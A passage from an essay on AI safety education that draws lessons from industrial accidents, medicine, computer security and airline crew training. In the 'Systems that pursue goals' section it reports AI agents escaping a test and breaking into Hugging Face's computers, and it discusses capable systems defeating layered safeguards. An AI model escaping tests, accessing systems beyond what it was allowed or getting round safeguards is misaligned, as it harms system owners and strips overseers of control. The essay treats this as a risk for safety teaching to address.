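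The quality of training inside a company also depends on what the company rewards. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the USS *Scorpion*, a submarine that sank in 1968 after the US Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to get it back into service sooner. They also claim that safety reviewers at AI companies can't veto a release, but they give no count of how often this is true. A graduate who already knows what a proper test looks like can at least recognize when her employer skips one.

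The objection mostly stands for frontier companies, though. The evidence from hospitals is that trainees copy the people who grade them, and engineers in a new job probably do too. A third-year safety course is unlikely to outweigh the influence of a manager who praises only fast launches.

### Systems that pursue goals

A reactor doesn't try to get around its relief valve, but many AI safety researchers fear that more capable systems will pursue goals over long periods without supervision and that some of those goals will conflict with human interests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI systems can already escape a test and get into someone else's computers.

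Multiplying the failure probabilities of layered safeguards is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A system that is trying to get past them undermines that assumption, because whatever gets it past one may work on the next. Some alignment researchers doubt that engineers could keep a much more capable system within any set of constraints.

Safety engineers do have experience with parts of a system that have their own goals, namely people. At Chernobyl, the grid controller in Kiev asked the plant to postpone a safety test, and the operators complied. According to Kroll and colleagues, the delay kept power output high so that nearby factories could meet their quarterly production quotas, and it left the late shift with a hazard it did not recognize. Dietterich, following Leveson, counts budget cuts among the disturbances a safety system must withstand. But the people at Chernobyl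 did not want the reactor to explode, and they were not smarter than the engineers who designed it. The comparison between people and AI systems gets weaker as AI systems become more capable.

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about AI as a disaster in itself, especially when they distract from risks in existing systems. A course could cover both kinds of risk, because the most reliable safeguard is often the same. Chemical engineers learn that it is better to remove a hazard than to guard against it, and an assistant that has no power to issue refunds can't issue an improper one, whatever its goals. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) applies a similar lesson from nuclear power, where engineers learned after Chernobyl not to rely on safety devices added to an unsafe reactor. It proposes teaching a model values from the start of its training, though nobody knows yet whether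 that would be enough.

Mittelstadt writes that problems with AI can rarely be traced to a single team member or action, which makes it harder to say what a good developer should have done. But engineering accidents are often hard to trace too. The Chemical Safety Board never found out which part of T2's cooling system failed, and people still dispute the cause at Bhopal. Teachers can still use such accidents, because they need only a decision that someone could have made differently.

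Some machine learning failures have a clear cause that students can learn from. Kroll and colleagues describe a program that chose patients for extra care by using the cost of their past treatment to measure how sick they were. In the US, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that this choice caused it. A student can understand the mistake in a few minutes and then ask whether other models measure what their designers care about. A chatbot's strange answer may not have such a clear cause.

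When the cause of an accident is unclear, people tend to blame whoever was nearest. Prosecutors charged the safety driver in Uber's 2018 crash with negligent homicide, although the software had also failed to recognize the woman the car hit. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes Leveson's lesson that operator error is a product of the environment. Medicine drew a similar lesson from *To Err Is Human*.

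### Computer security and aviation

Computer security may be a closer match, since its practitioners need no license and face opponents who adapt. Much of its teaching grew out of attacks. In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that disabled thousands of computers on the early internet, and the US government soon funded a response center at Carnegie Mellon. About ten years later the National Security Agency began recognizing universities that taught security well, and the government then started paying students' tuition in return for public service. Students also taught themselves through hacking contests. In 2002 Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features for about two months and gave some 8,500 staff security training. The main curriculum guidelines for computer science did not give security its own area until 2013, and ABET began requiring secure computing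 in all computing degrees around 2019, some 30 years after the worm. Security became compulsory no faster than process safety did, but scholarships, contests and worried employers had already drawn many students to it.

Aviation is a better guide to training inside companies. In 1978 a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem and his colleagues failed to press him about the fuel. NASA held a workshop on such accidents the next year. By 1981 United was teaching its crews to share information and challenge one another, and US regulators required this training for airline pilots from 1998. Pilots received it mainly from their airlines, which repeat it throughout a pilot's career. Kroll and colleagues say that some team training can substantially improve safety when it helps people overcome hierarchy, but that a junior pilot's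 objection succeeds only if the airline has already decided to accept the short-term loss. AI companies could run similar exercises, for example by having a junior engineer try to stop a simulated release. But airlines had stronger reasons to take the training seriously, because a regulator could ground them and their own pilots were on the planes.
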